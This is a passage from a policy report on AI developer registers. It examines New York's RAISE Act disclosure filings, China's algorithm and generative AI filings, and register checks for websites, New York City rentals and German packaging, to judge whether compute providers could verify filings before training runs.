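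In the statement, a developer gives its name and any other names it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three people officials can contact. A privately held developer also lists everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. This threshold is stricter than the 25% that Egan and Heim suggested for providers' own identity checks. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more, which will usually mean one parent company or nobody. The office can ask for further information on the form.

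A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. A new training run does not count as a material change, because the statement does not have to list training runs. A developer could therefore file in January 2027 and train five models before it had to file again.

Section 1428 gives the office no power to reject a complete statement, so this is a registration and not a licence. It still has more legal force than the EU's duty to notify, because New York makes it unlawful to train without a required filing. A developer that misses the EU deadline has breached a reporting duty, but the AI Act does not forbid it to train. Cloud contracts commonly prohibit illegal use of the service, so a provider may already be free to refuse a customer that should have filed in New York and has not.

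The developers that file pay the office's running costs in proportional shares, although the section does not define the basis for those shares. Few developers may file. If ten companies split a budget of $10 million equally, each would pay $1 million, and an eleventh would save each of the others about $91,000. Registered developers therefore have a small financial reason to report a rival that has not filed.

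The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed in the earlier example, 100,000 chips cost $300,000 an hour, so a day's fine would pay for 12 seconds of computing. The office must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the fine. A run on 100,000 B200s could pass 10^26 operations in 13 days, probably before any hearing, and section 1428 does not let the office stop it. A provider that withheld the chips would harm the developer much more than the fine would.

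### Whether a developer must file before its first run

The list is most useful for checking a company that has never trained a model of this size, but the law is unclear about when such a company has to file. The New York State Senate's bill S. 8828, which contains the final text of the Act, defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this means a model only becomes a frontier model once its training has passed that number. But the bill defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or "intends to use" that much computing power. This seems to cover a company whose training has just begun.

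Suppose a carmaker with $20 billion in annual sales rents 100,000 B200s in New York to train its first frontier model, starting on 1 March 2027. At 40% utilisation, the model passes the threshold of 10^26 operations on about 14 March. On 28 February the carmaker has not started training anything, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duty to file. On 1 March it starts training, intending to cross the threshold. If that intention is enough to make it a frontier developer, it breaks the law that day unless the office already has its statement. If the model has to cross the threshold first, the carmaker has almost two more weeks to file.

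The law is better read as setting the earlier date. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make words in a law redundant, and "initiated" and "intends to use" would add almost nothing if the duty began only at the threshold. The ban on developing a frontier model without a statement would also cover only further training of models that had already crossed the threshold. A company should therefore file before it starts. But no court has ruled on this, and a customer that was not on the list on 1 March could argue that it was still within the law.

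As in the EU, a provider can avoid this argument by requiring the developer to file before it gets access to the chips. Section 1428 does not forbid early filing, although the office might hesitate to list a company that is not yet a large frontier developer. The office could use its rulemaking power to settle the date.

Companies that have already trained a frontier model must file by 1 January if they still offer or run it in New York. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act has no grace period for older models. Once these companies have filed, they will normally be on the list before their next training run.

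New York's law also avoids two of the EU's difficulties, which concern in-house models and research. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but leaves "develop" and "operate" undefined, so in their ordinary meaning they include a model that only the developer's staff use. The legislature clearly had such models in mind, because large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law has no general exclusion for research, so a commercial developer could not avoid filing by saying that its model was still an experiment.

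The other difficulty concerns companies that modify another developer's model. In the EU, their duties can depend on how much computation the original took, whereas New York defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model with little computation therefore does not seem to become a frontier developer, and its compute provider has no need to investigate the original.

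### What a provider could learn from the list

A provider that finds its customer on the list will know that the company has filed a statement at some point, but not whether the statement is still valid. Section 1428 requires a "current" statement and payment of the assessment, but it directs the office to publish a list of developers "who have filed", which could still include a company whose statement had expired or which had not paid. The office could easily fix this by printing an expiry date next to each name and removing companies that do not pay.

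The law excludes only the contact people from the list. The office could therefore publish each developer's business names, addresses and owners, which would help a provider whose customer signs the contract under an unfamiliar name, but it could also publish only company names. The business names on the statement are the developer's own, so they might not include a subsidiary that rents chips on its behalf.

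The statement does not have to mention any training run, so a provider cannot use the list to tell whether the state knows about the run it is about to host. It can confirm only that the customer has identified itself to the regulator. One advantage is that looking up an established developer reveals no secrets. But if a newcomer such as a carmaker or a bank appeared on the list, that would suggest to its competitors that it was training a very large model.

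The Act does not require a provider to consult the list. There is a weak argument that a provider could be fined for hosting a training run if the developer has not filed a disclosure. The daily fine applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a disclosure. The Act does not define that term, and a company that hosts a training run could conceivably count as a person who helps to develop such a model. But the fine is for failing to file a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

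### Large runs that need no filing

A frontier developer is large only if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls or that have the same controlling owner. Money from investors is not revenue, so a well-funded start-up could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations before it had sold anything, and it would not count as large. Such a run would need 31 million B200 chip-hours, which would cost about $93 million at $3 per chip-hour. If a large technology company owned a minority stake in the start-up but did not control it, the technology company's revenue would not count towards the threshold.

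The test also lags behind a company's growth. A developer with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not have to file until 1 January 2028, even if it trained frontier models before then. Frontier developers below the limit must still report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a short report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Neither duty produces a document that a provider could ask for before training.

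The exemption for universities covers only Empire AI, a consortium of the state's research institutions, and accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model on chips in New York would not be exempt, and the largest universities have revenue well above $500 million. The Act appears not to cover government laboratories, because it applies to a "person", defined as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation.

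Location is the hardest limit for a provider to check. The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A cluster in the state is enough, even if it does only a tenth of the work in a run shared by several sites. But if the carmaker rented its chips in Ohio and its engineers worked in Michigan, it would probably not have to file until it offered the model to New Yorkers. If some of the engineers controlled the run from Manhattan, the carmaker could be developing the model partly in New York from the first day. The provider in Ohio would have to ask where the team worked, and the Act does not specify how much work in New York is enough.

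This gap mainly affects newcomers. A developer that already offers a frontier model in New York must file because of that model, so it will be on the list even if it trains its next one in Texas. A newcomer missing from the list may be exempt or in breach.

### The portal and the enforcers

The Department of Financial Services said that its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers have until 1 January to register. On 21 September, seven weeks before the portal opened, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that DIGIT had just made its first full-time appointment.

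DIGIT does not appear to have published a list or any rules by early December. It has no duty to publish the list before the Act takes effect, and section 1428 sets no deadline for publishing it after that and no schedule for updating it. If DIGIT updated the list once a month, a provider that checked the day after its customer filed could wrongly conclude that the customer had not filed. Until DIGIT sets a schedule, a provider should accept a copy of the customer's statement as temporary proof of filing.

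DIGIT can impose the daily fine, but the state attorney general, Letitia James, can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) links these amounts to registration, but the law is less clear. The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to "publish or transmit" a document the Act requires. A disclosure statement probably counts, since a developer has to send it to the office, and under section 1428 the daily fine comes on top of any other penalty. The developer could reply that the legislature set a specific penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file and did not intend the larger penalty to apply as well. A spokesperson gave Chip Dispatch's source no specifics when asked how the state would act against companies that do not register.

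On 17 November James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will head it. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the unit will be part of that division and is still hiring. It will also deal with online scams, data security and chatbots that harm children. The public complains about those problems but probably won't complain about a missing disclosure statement, so the unit may depend on DIGIT, rival developers or compute providers to report one.

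DIGIT could make the register more useful without a new law. It sets the form's contents and can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. This power seems broad enough to cover a short notice before each training run, or a reference number that a provider could look up. DIGIT probably could not order cloud companies to check the register, because the Act gives them no duties as hosts for the office to implement.

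The legislature could require compute providers to check the register before renting out computing power. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second act that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing resources that AI companies use. Compute providers would be the obvious candidates to enforce such a limit. Requiring them to check the register would be a much milder use of the same power. Congress could invalidate either measure by overriding state laws on AI development.

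### California, Illinois and South Korea

Compute providers operate in many places, so New York's register would be more useful if other places had compatible ones. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could probably share disclosure statements in the same way, but New York may be the only one that collects them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the New York, California and Illinois laws by the Washington think tank AEI, summarises their subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

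California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Chip Dispatch, the law requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not appear to create a register, and a published framework is not evidence about a particular training run. StateScoop reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independent audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. Registration could be one of those requirements, but there is no sign yet that California plans it.

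Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties and requires independent audits of developers' compliance. It does not appear to create a register either. A provider could ask to see the auditor's report, which would be better evidence of how a developer behaves than an entry on New York's list. But a developer preparing its first large run might not have a report, because an audit examines what a company has already done.

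South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies responsible for the largest AI systems to manage those systems' risks and submit the results to the science ministry. Some foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country and report the appointment to the ministry. A provider could ask a customer for a copy of either submission, but the Act does not appear to create a public register of developers or training runs that the provider could check it against.

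## China's algorithm and generative AI filings

China already requires app stores to check, before they list an app that generates text, images or sound, whether its AI service has filed with the regulator. They must also reject or remove apps that break the rules. Most filings have a number that anyone can look up. But the duty to file covers only services offered to the public in China, so a developer can lawfully train a model of any size without filing.

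### Four procedures that are easy to confuse

China introduced the algorithm filing before the generative AI filing. Since March 2022, companies that use algorithms to select what people in China see online have had to file if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, lists news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and shopping suggestions as examples of what the rules cover. The rules do not define influence over public opinion, and in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), Han Kun advises companies to read the phrase broadly, because any service that is open to unspecified users or lets them post comments might qualify.

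A company files through the national regulator's website within ten working days of starting the service. It submits its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, its own assessment of the algorithm's safety and a summary for publication. Each algorithm has its own entry on the list, so one company can have many entries. Han Kun (2023) counted 223 filed algorithms in January 2023, including 13 from a single company.

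The second procedure extends the first to synthetic media. The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (2022), in force since January 2023, cover software that generates or edits text, speech, images, video or virtual scenes. This includes question-and-answer dialogue, so the provisions apply to chatbots. They also require filings from "technical supporters" of such services, which according to Han Kun include the companies that supply the underlying model. Everyone who files must display the filing number prominently, with a link to the public entry.

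The third is a fuller filing for generative AI services, which followed the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing. A guide by the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains that the company applies to the provincial office of the internet regulator, which passes the application to the national office, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Cyberspace Administration then publishes a number for each service that completes the procedure.

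The fourth is a lighter registration for services that use someone else's filed model, usually through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. For example, a travel agency that builds a public chatbot on a filed model registers the chatbot with the local office.

| Procedure | Who must act | When | Where | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm filing | Companies whose recommendation services could influence public opinion | Within ten working days of starting the service | National online system | Number and public entry for the algorithm |
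| Synthetic-media filing | Companies offering such services, and their technical supporters | Same procedure | Same system | Number and link that the company must display |
| Generative AI filing | Companies offering generative AI to the public | In practice before launch | Provincial office, then national regulator | Number on the national list |
| Local registration | Companies whose public service calls a filed model | In practice before launch | Local office | Launch number |

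A public chatbot can need both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing, so a compute provider that asks a customer for "the filing number" may get the wrong one.

Use of the last two procedures has grown quickly. In its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, respectively, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

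The filings also cover new kinds of service. In July 2026 the regulator announced the first seven filings for generative AI that runs on a phone, including Apple Intelligence, according to the Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). New rules on services that imitate a human companion took effect the same month, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A December 2025 draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, described these as products that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The first such service completed its filing in September or October.

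### Whether a filing is really an approval

Companies have until ten working days after launch to submit the algorithm filing, which suggests that the filing is not an approval to launch.

The generative AI filing looks more like an approval, because the assessment behind it is substantive. Jia Kai, a policy scholar writing for a Tsinghua University research centre, describes technical requirements from February 2024 that cover the training data, the model and the company's safeguards. A national standard with the same three parts, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Han Kun says that, in practice, assessments also look at a company's organisation, staffing, internal rules and procedures for reviewing content.

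An office has 30 working days to deal with an algorithm filing, but Han Kun found in 2023 that companies usually needed two to three months because they had to correct or add to their documents. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing time for large models to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This guidance suggests that officials do more than store the documents.

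Some evidence also counts against calling the filing a licence. Jia points out that the 2024 requirements are not mandatory, and that their effect depends on how regulators, developers and outside assessors use them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the 2025 standard as *Cybersecurity Technology*. Its translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

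Chinese lawyers also disagree about the algorithm filing. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, Liu Tianlong (2025) argues that uncertainty about the filing's legal nature has hindered the system. Liu would treat the filing as an administrative fact, meaning roughly that the regulator records information without granting or removing a right. He also criticises the rules for not making clear what companies must submit and how much the public may see.

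On the available evidence, the generative AI filing works as an approval for launching a public service, whatever its legal name, while the algorithm filing is closer to a registration. The refusal rate would help settle the question, but the regulator's notices count only completed filings, which leaves out any company that gave up after repeated corrections. The difference between the two filings affects how far lawmakers could extend either one. If a compute provider had to see a completed generative AI filing before supplying chips for training, the regulator would in effect be licensing training runs.

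### Why there may be nothing to check before training

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023) notes that the regulator added this exemption after public comments on an April 2023 draft, and that it greatly reduces the burden on companies still developing a model. In the EU, by contrast, lawyers still disagree about whether the research exclusion covers training.

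None of the four procedures has a compute threshold. A start-up that adapts a small model for a public chatbot has to file, while a company that trains a model with 10^27 operations for its own engineers does not.

Suppose a developer in Shanghai rents a large cluster from 1 January to 31 March, trains a new model and applies for a filing on 1 April. If the procedure takes two months, it would receive its filing number around 1 June. A compute provider that checked for the filing on 1 January would find nothing, even though the developer had followed the law.

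The developer could not solve this by filing early, as it could in the EU or New York. The Chinese filing includes an assessment of the model's answers, and an untrained model has none to assess. The developer therefore could not give a provider the completed filing until training was over.

An established developer will have filings for earlier services, but these don't cover the next run and may not identify the current version of a model. In September and October 2026, 133 new services joined the list and only one service changed its filing. Chinese developers release new versions far more often than that, so many updates probably go out under an existing filing number.

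Some models will never need a filing. A developer may keep a model for research, use it only inside the company or offer it only to customers abroad. The limits of these exemptions are not always clear, and Han Kun gives several cases in which companies could misjudge them:

- A developer that sells only to businesses may still be serving the public if a customer uses the model to answer questions from shoppers.
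- A test version may count as a public service once enough people are using it.
- A company that puts its own interface on another company's model can count as offering generative AI itself.

The measures cover foreign companies, like Chinese ones, if they offer a service to the public in China, but not if they only rent chips there to train a model for other markets.

A future law could add a duty at the training stage. Merits & Tree reported in July 2026 that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, wanted to speed up work on a national AI law. It is not yet clear whether that law would cover training runs.

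### How app stores check filings

Article 13 of the synthetic-media provisions is the closest existing law to a registration check for AI. It requires app stores and other platforms that distribute apps to verify the security assessment and filing of any app that generates synthetic media. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

Huawei, which runs one of China's large app stores, publishes its document requirements for generative AI apps. The developer must upload a screenshot of the app's entry in the national algorithm filing system, a security assessment report, and a screenshot showing that the authorities have marked the assessment "Passed" or "Approved". The developer must also show how the app labels AI-generated content.

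Huawei must then confirm that the documents belong to this app and this developer. Under its guidance on security assessments, the service name in the report must match the app's name, and the organisation must match the developer. A developer may not use another company's assessment, even with permission.

The algorithm filing is more flexible. If the app uses a partner's technology, the developer can submit the partner's filing with their cooperation agreement, which should include details such as the algorithm's name or number.

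Huawei's reviewers can look up an algorithm filing on the public search page instead of relying on the screenshot. The assessment result is harder to confirm. Developers submit the report through their account on a platform that Han Kun says the police run, and an app store may have only the screenshot as evidence. A signed receipt would let the store confirm the result.

Huawei's list also shows how the procedures get mixed up in practice. Huawei asks for the algorithm filing and the police assessment, but for most generative AI apps its list does not mention the number that the Cyberspace Administration issues after the fuller filing. The exception is services that imitate a human companion, which also need a filing and an assessment from the provincial internet regulator.

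On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the generative AI measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services. It told the developers they lacked the permits needed to operate in China and referred them to the synthetic-media provisions, according to Han Kun. As an example, it cited a permit from the industry ministry, which does not run the algorithm filing.

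In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against AI abuses, with unfiled and unregistered models among its first targets. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents. That total includes products with other faults, such as missing labels and poor content filters, so it does not show how many companies had failed to file. During the campaign, Huawei added a dedicated review of generative AI filings to its app store. Article 13 had been in force for more than three years by then, which suggests that app stores may not check every filing closely until the regulator takes an interest.

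### Checking before a model goes public

A compute provider could use the Chinese filings later, when the developer rents chips to run the finished model for the public. The Shanghai developer would come back in June with its new number. The provider would look it up, compare the company and service names with the contract, and confirm that the product displays the same number. The developer would not have to reveal anything confidential, since the regulator already requires services to show the model's name and its filing or launch number.

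The provider would need to allow for delays in the national list. The Cyberspace Administration published its notice for September and October on 20 November, so a service that completed its filing on 1 September could have waited 80 days to appear. Provincial offices publish their own lists between national notices. Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reported 36 new filings in Guangdong on 24 November. A provider that could not find a new customer on the national list should check the provincial one before refusing the customer.

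A customer without a filing number might be running the model for its own staff or for users abroad, so the provider would have to ask. The provider could test the answer better than a claim about a planned training run, because a public chatbot is easy to find and open. A service that runs on a phone may need no rented chips after training, so this check would miss it. The phone maker or app store is the better place to check those services.

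No rule described here requires cloud companies to make this check. Article 13 applies to platforms that distribute apps, so a cloud company with its own app marketplace would have to check the apps sold there, but not the customers who rent its chips. It is less clear whether the article covers websites where developers download models. A model is not an app, but a regulator might argue that the difference is small.

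A cloud company might also count as a technical supporter, because the definition covers anyone who provides technical support for a synthetic-media service. The provisions require a technical supporter to file its own algorithm but not to verify anyone else's, and a company that only rents out chips has no such algorithm to file.

Cloud companies can still ask for a filing number in their contracts, and have reason to if their customers risk being shut down. Han Kun expected in 2023 that buyers in finance, telecommunications and healthcare would eventually demand filings from their AI suppliers. Regulators could make the check mandatory by adding cloud companies to Article 13 alongside app stores, much as they already require hosting companies to check a website's separate filing. Requiring a check before training would take a larger change, because developers would first need a way to file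 a short notice of the planned run before the model exists.

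## Laws that already make private companies check a public register

Hosting companies in China, booking platforms in New York City and warehouse companies in Germany must confirm that certain customers are on an official register before serving them. The German results suggest that such a check can get companies to register that the authorities could not reach themselves, but other rules changed at the same time, so the check's effect is hard to isolate. These laws also cover thousands of small operators, whereas only a few dozen companies train the largest AI models.

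### Websites in China

A public website hosted on a server in mainland China needs an ICP (Internet Content Provider) number from the industry ministry. According to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites, a site that only gives information needs just a filing, while one that sells goods or services needs a licence. The number must appear on the home page, and anyone can look up a domain name on the ministry's website. This filing is separate from the ones companies make for algorithms and generative AI.

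The hosting company, which rents out the server, must do the check. According to Huawei Cloud's *ICP Filing*, a public site cannot go on a server in mainland China until it has an ICP filing number. *Why ICP Filing is Needed*, a help page from the Chinese cloud company UCloud, says the ministry's rules require hosts to record the filing details of the sites they connect. UCloud therefore connects a domain only if its details are in UCloud's own filing system. This check would reject a number copied from another site and, it seems, a genuine number obtained through a different host. An order code for training runs would similarly tie a developer's notification to one rental.

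The ministry's rules, translated in AppInChina's *Administrative Measures for the Filing of Non-Commercial Internet Information Services*, also let a website's operator entrust the filing to its host, and Huawei Cloud tells customers that the host must submit it. A host that submits the application itself does not have to worry about a forged receipt. A compute provider could likewise submit a developer's notification. The developer could first encrypt the contents with the regulator's public key so that the provider could not read them.

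The immediate penalty for a missing number falls on the website. Cloudflare reports that Chinese hosts have instructions to shut down any site without one, often without notice. A host that ignored these instructions would be defying the ministry that oversees its own licence, which probably deters hosts more than a fine would.

Foreign cloud brands apply the rule too. Microsoft Azure's *Domain names without ICP filing could be blocked after August 18th, 2016* (2016) warned customers of Azure's Chinese service, which the local company 21Vianet operates, that they could lose access if they had not filed. The warning suggests that the check had not kept all unfiled sites from going online.

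No official figures appear to exist for the number of websites that filed because of the check, or the number of sites that their hosts have cut off. The filing requirement covers every public site on a mainland server, so there is no obvious group of unchecked Chinese sites to compare with the checked ones.

Websites hosted outside the mainland fall outside the rule, and Alibaba Cloud tells customers that they need no ICP filing. Some owners have no other option, because Huawei Cloud's conditions require a company to have a registered business in the mainland and a foreign individual to have a permanent residence permit. If those owners host their sites elsewhere, they do so because they can't meet the conditions, not because of the check.

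Websites hosted abroad usually load more slowly for visitors in China. According to Cloudflare, an owner who tries to fix this with a delivery network that keeps copies of the site inside China still needs the filing. A training run has no visitors, so a developer that moved one abroad would not have this problem.

### Short-term rentals in New York City

New York City's Local Law 18, adopted in January 2022, requires people who offer short-term rentals to register with the city's Office of Special Enforcement. Booking platforms such as Airbnb must verify the registration through a city system before processing a transaction, and may not process transactions for unregistered rentals (NYC Office of Special Enforcement, *Registration Law*).

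Enforcement began on 5 September 2023, starting with the platforms. The office's director, Christian Klossner, said in FOX Business' *Airbnb and Vrbo hosts under new restrictions* that the first phase would make sure platforms were using the system correctly and had stopped processing unverified transactions. The city could supervise a few platforms much more easily than inspect thousands of homes.

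Brick Underground's *NYC's new registration system for Airbnb and other short-term rental hosts* puts the fines at up to $5,000 for a host and $1,500 for a platform. A $1,500 fine is small, but if a platform earned $150 from the booking it was fined for, the fine would be ten times what it earned.

New York City's Office of Special Enforcement granted more than 460 new host registrations in the year to June 2026, which brought the number of active hosts to over 3,500 (*New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*, 2026). The office also estimates that people were using as many as 18,000 homes as illegal short-term rentals by 2018.

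The estimate of 18,000 illegal rentals dates from five years before enforcement began, and the 3,500 figure counts legal hosts, so the difference between them does not measure how many illegal rentals the check removed. The announcement gives no count of listings removed. It also gives no count of hosts who found guests without a platform or switched to stays of 30 days or more, which the city's short-term rules do not restrict.

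The check must also be distinguished from the rules on who may register. NYC Office of Special Enforcement's *What is Local Law 18* says the city has limited short-term rentals since the 1960s. For stays of under 30 days, a host may take at most two guests and must live in the home and stay there with them. Renting out a whole apartment for such a short stay was therefore illegal long before platforms had to check registration numbers.

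Local Law 18 also bars rent-regulated homes and public housing from registration, and it lets owners put their buildings on a list that prevents anyone there from registering. More than 14,000 owners and managers have done so. The office rejected 65 applications for rent-regulated homes in the latest year, down from 86 the year before.

The old rules still seem to account for many refusals. Among applicants refused for not correcting their application, 74% had not proved that they lived in the home permanently. Airbnb called the new rules a blow to the tourism economy. The office replies that the law is not a ban, because it only prevents rentals that were already illegal. That is largely true of the check, but not of the new restrictions on rent-regulated homes and listed buildings.

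A host can also get a valid number with a false application. In the latest year the office revoked registrations for the first time. It revoked 17 and had another 15 revocations pending, all because the hosts had made false statements. These 32 cases are less than 1% of active registrations, but they include only the hosts who were caught. A platform could not have spotted them, since the numbers were genuine. Once the city revokes a registration, however, the next verification should fail, so the platform can find out without the host telling it.

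### Packaging in Germany

Since 1993, companies that sell packaged goods in Germany have had to pay for recycling the packaging, but many did not. A packaging act that took effect in 2019 therefore created a public register called LUCID. The foundation that runs the register, the Zentrale Stelle Verpackungsregister (ZSVR), describes the results in *From 55,000 to 1,000,000*.

Since July 2022, two kinds of company have had to check the register. Online marketplaces cannot let a seller offer goods unless the seller has registered and arranged to pay for recycling. Fulfilment companies, which store, pack and ship goods for online sellers, cannot work for a seller that has not done both. The German government's 2021 bill introduced these checks to improve enforcement against mail-order sellers, especially those abroad. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, had proposed much the same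 rule for packaging, batteries and electrical goods. It reasoned that unregistered companies were already banned from selling and that the check would enforce that ban.

The marketplace can download an extract of the whole register, by hand or automatically, according to ZSVR's *Digitally check your business partners' registration status*. The extract lists each company's name, registration number, tax number, country, types of packaging and authorised representative. The tax number helps the marketplace detect a seller that uses another company's registration.

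Lizenzero's *German Packaging Act*, a guide from a company that sells packaging licences, warns that a marketplace may also reject an honest seller's genuine number if the seller's details on the marketplace differ from those in the register. The register extract also doesn't show whether the seller has a contract to pay for recycling, so the marketplace had to find that out another way, usually by asking the seller for confirmation.

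The legal basis changed on 12 August 2026, when a packaging regulation began to apply across the EU. Under its text in EUR-Lex, a marketplace must obtain a seller's registration number and the seller's own statement that it complies with the recycling rules before admitting the seller. The marketplace must then make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is complete and reliable. Fulfilment companies must do the same when they sign a contract. If they find a mistake, they must ask the seller to correct it, and suspend the service if the seller does not. They must give reasons for the suspension, and the seller can challenge it in court.

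Germany's new act, printed in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Anpassung des Verpackungsrechts und anderer Rechtsbereiche* (2026), also keeps a flat ban on fulfilment companies handling goods if the company responsible for their packaging has not registered. A fulfilment company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €100,000, as does the company that failed to register. From 12 February 2027, a marketplace can also be fined up to €100,000 if it does not collect the seller's statement of compliance.

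The duty to collect the registration number falls under a different set of rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, governs enforcement for the largest marketplaces. That act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The number of companies on record rose from 55,000 before the 2019 act to more than a million by April 2024. Nearly 750,000 of them first registered after the start of 2022, so the register roughly quadrupled in a little over two years.

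The marketplaces' checks do not account for the whole rise in registrations. ZSVR's *Legal amendments effective 1 July 2022* shows that the duty to register expanded to every type of packaging on the same day that the marketplaces' duty to check began. Many German companies, such as bakeries that had bought bags with the recycling fee already paid, had to register for the first time whether or not they sold anything online.

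The foreign registrations are better evidence. More than 400,000 of the new entries came from China. German authorities had little power over a small seller in Shenzhen before 2022, and widening the duty gave them no more, but a marketplace could close the seller's account. Most sellers who posted goods to German households already had to register, so for many the main change was the check. Growth in online trade from China must explain some of the increase, but the check probably explains a good part of it.

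Marketplaces must also check sellers of electrical goods against a second German register, but its figures do not isolate the effect of the check. Stiftung ear (2025), the foundation that runs the register, reports that registrations rose from 4,840 to 222,700 over two decades. Much of that growth came before the check began. A company may also need several registrations, and in 2025 about 70,000 manufacturers and representatives held roughly 222,400.

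Neither foundation appears to publish a count of borrowed numbers or of listings that marketplaces removed. The ZSVR reports that it referred more than 20,000 suspected offences to state authorities between 2019 and April 2024, but that figure covers every kind of breach of the packaging act. Some sellers may have moved to their own web shops, where no marketplace checks them, though any fulfilment company they use has to.

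### What carries over to AI training

All three checks make up for a regulator's limited reach. German officials could not write to 400,000 sellers in China, and New York City could not inspect every apartment. Requiring a few large companies to check a register made the problem manageable for the authorities. Klossner makes this point about New York, where the office can now pursue the remaining illegal rentals directly.

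A registration check would add little for well-known AI developers, because a regulator with a list of 30 could telephone all of them in a week. It would be more useful for finding newcomers that nobody expected to train a large model, and for giving late notification a more serious consequence than a small fine.

The small numbers also make the check easier. If 30 developers each started four large runs a year, their compute providers would make 120 checks a year. At one working day per check, that is about half of one person's job. Nobody would need to build an automatic system like the German one, and an employee could sort out the mismatched names that cause a computer to reject a genuine entry. A mistaken refusal would leave very expensive chips idle.

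But almost everyone in the business has to be on the existing registers, which is not true of the AI schemes.

| | Chinese websites | New York City rentals | German packaging | AI duties in the EU and New York State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What an entry identifies | A domain and its operator | A home and its host | A company | A model in the EU, a company in New York |
| What triggers the duty | A public site on a mainland server | A short-term rental in the city | Supplying packaging in Germany | A large training run, with conditions on the market, location or revenue |
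| What a missing entry usually means | A breach | A breach | A breach | A breach or an exemption |

Germany requires every company that supplies packaging to register, but it reduces the burden on small companies by letting those that supply less than ten tonnes a year report their quantities in a simpler way. A marketplace can therefore refuse any seller that has no registration number, without first working out how much packaging the seller uses. The short filing for exempt customers of compute providers would likewise let a provider refuse any customer that has no number, without first working out whether the customer is exempt.

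Germany also publishes the date a company left the register and keeps the entry visible for about three years. A compute provider could use a similar record to distinguish a developer whose registration has lapsed from one that never registered.

The three laws differ in how easily the regulated activity can move elsewhere. An apartment in New York cannot move, and a seller that wants German customers has to supply Germany. A website's owner can choose a server in another country, and so can an AI developer. The EU's duty to notify, like the packaging duty, depends on the market served, so it can still apply to a training run abroad. But if only computing providers in the EU had to check registration, that run would go ahead without a check. The packaging rule avoids this gap because the marketplace has to check any seller that offers goods to people in the EU, wherever the seller is based.

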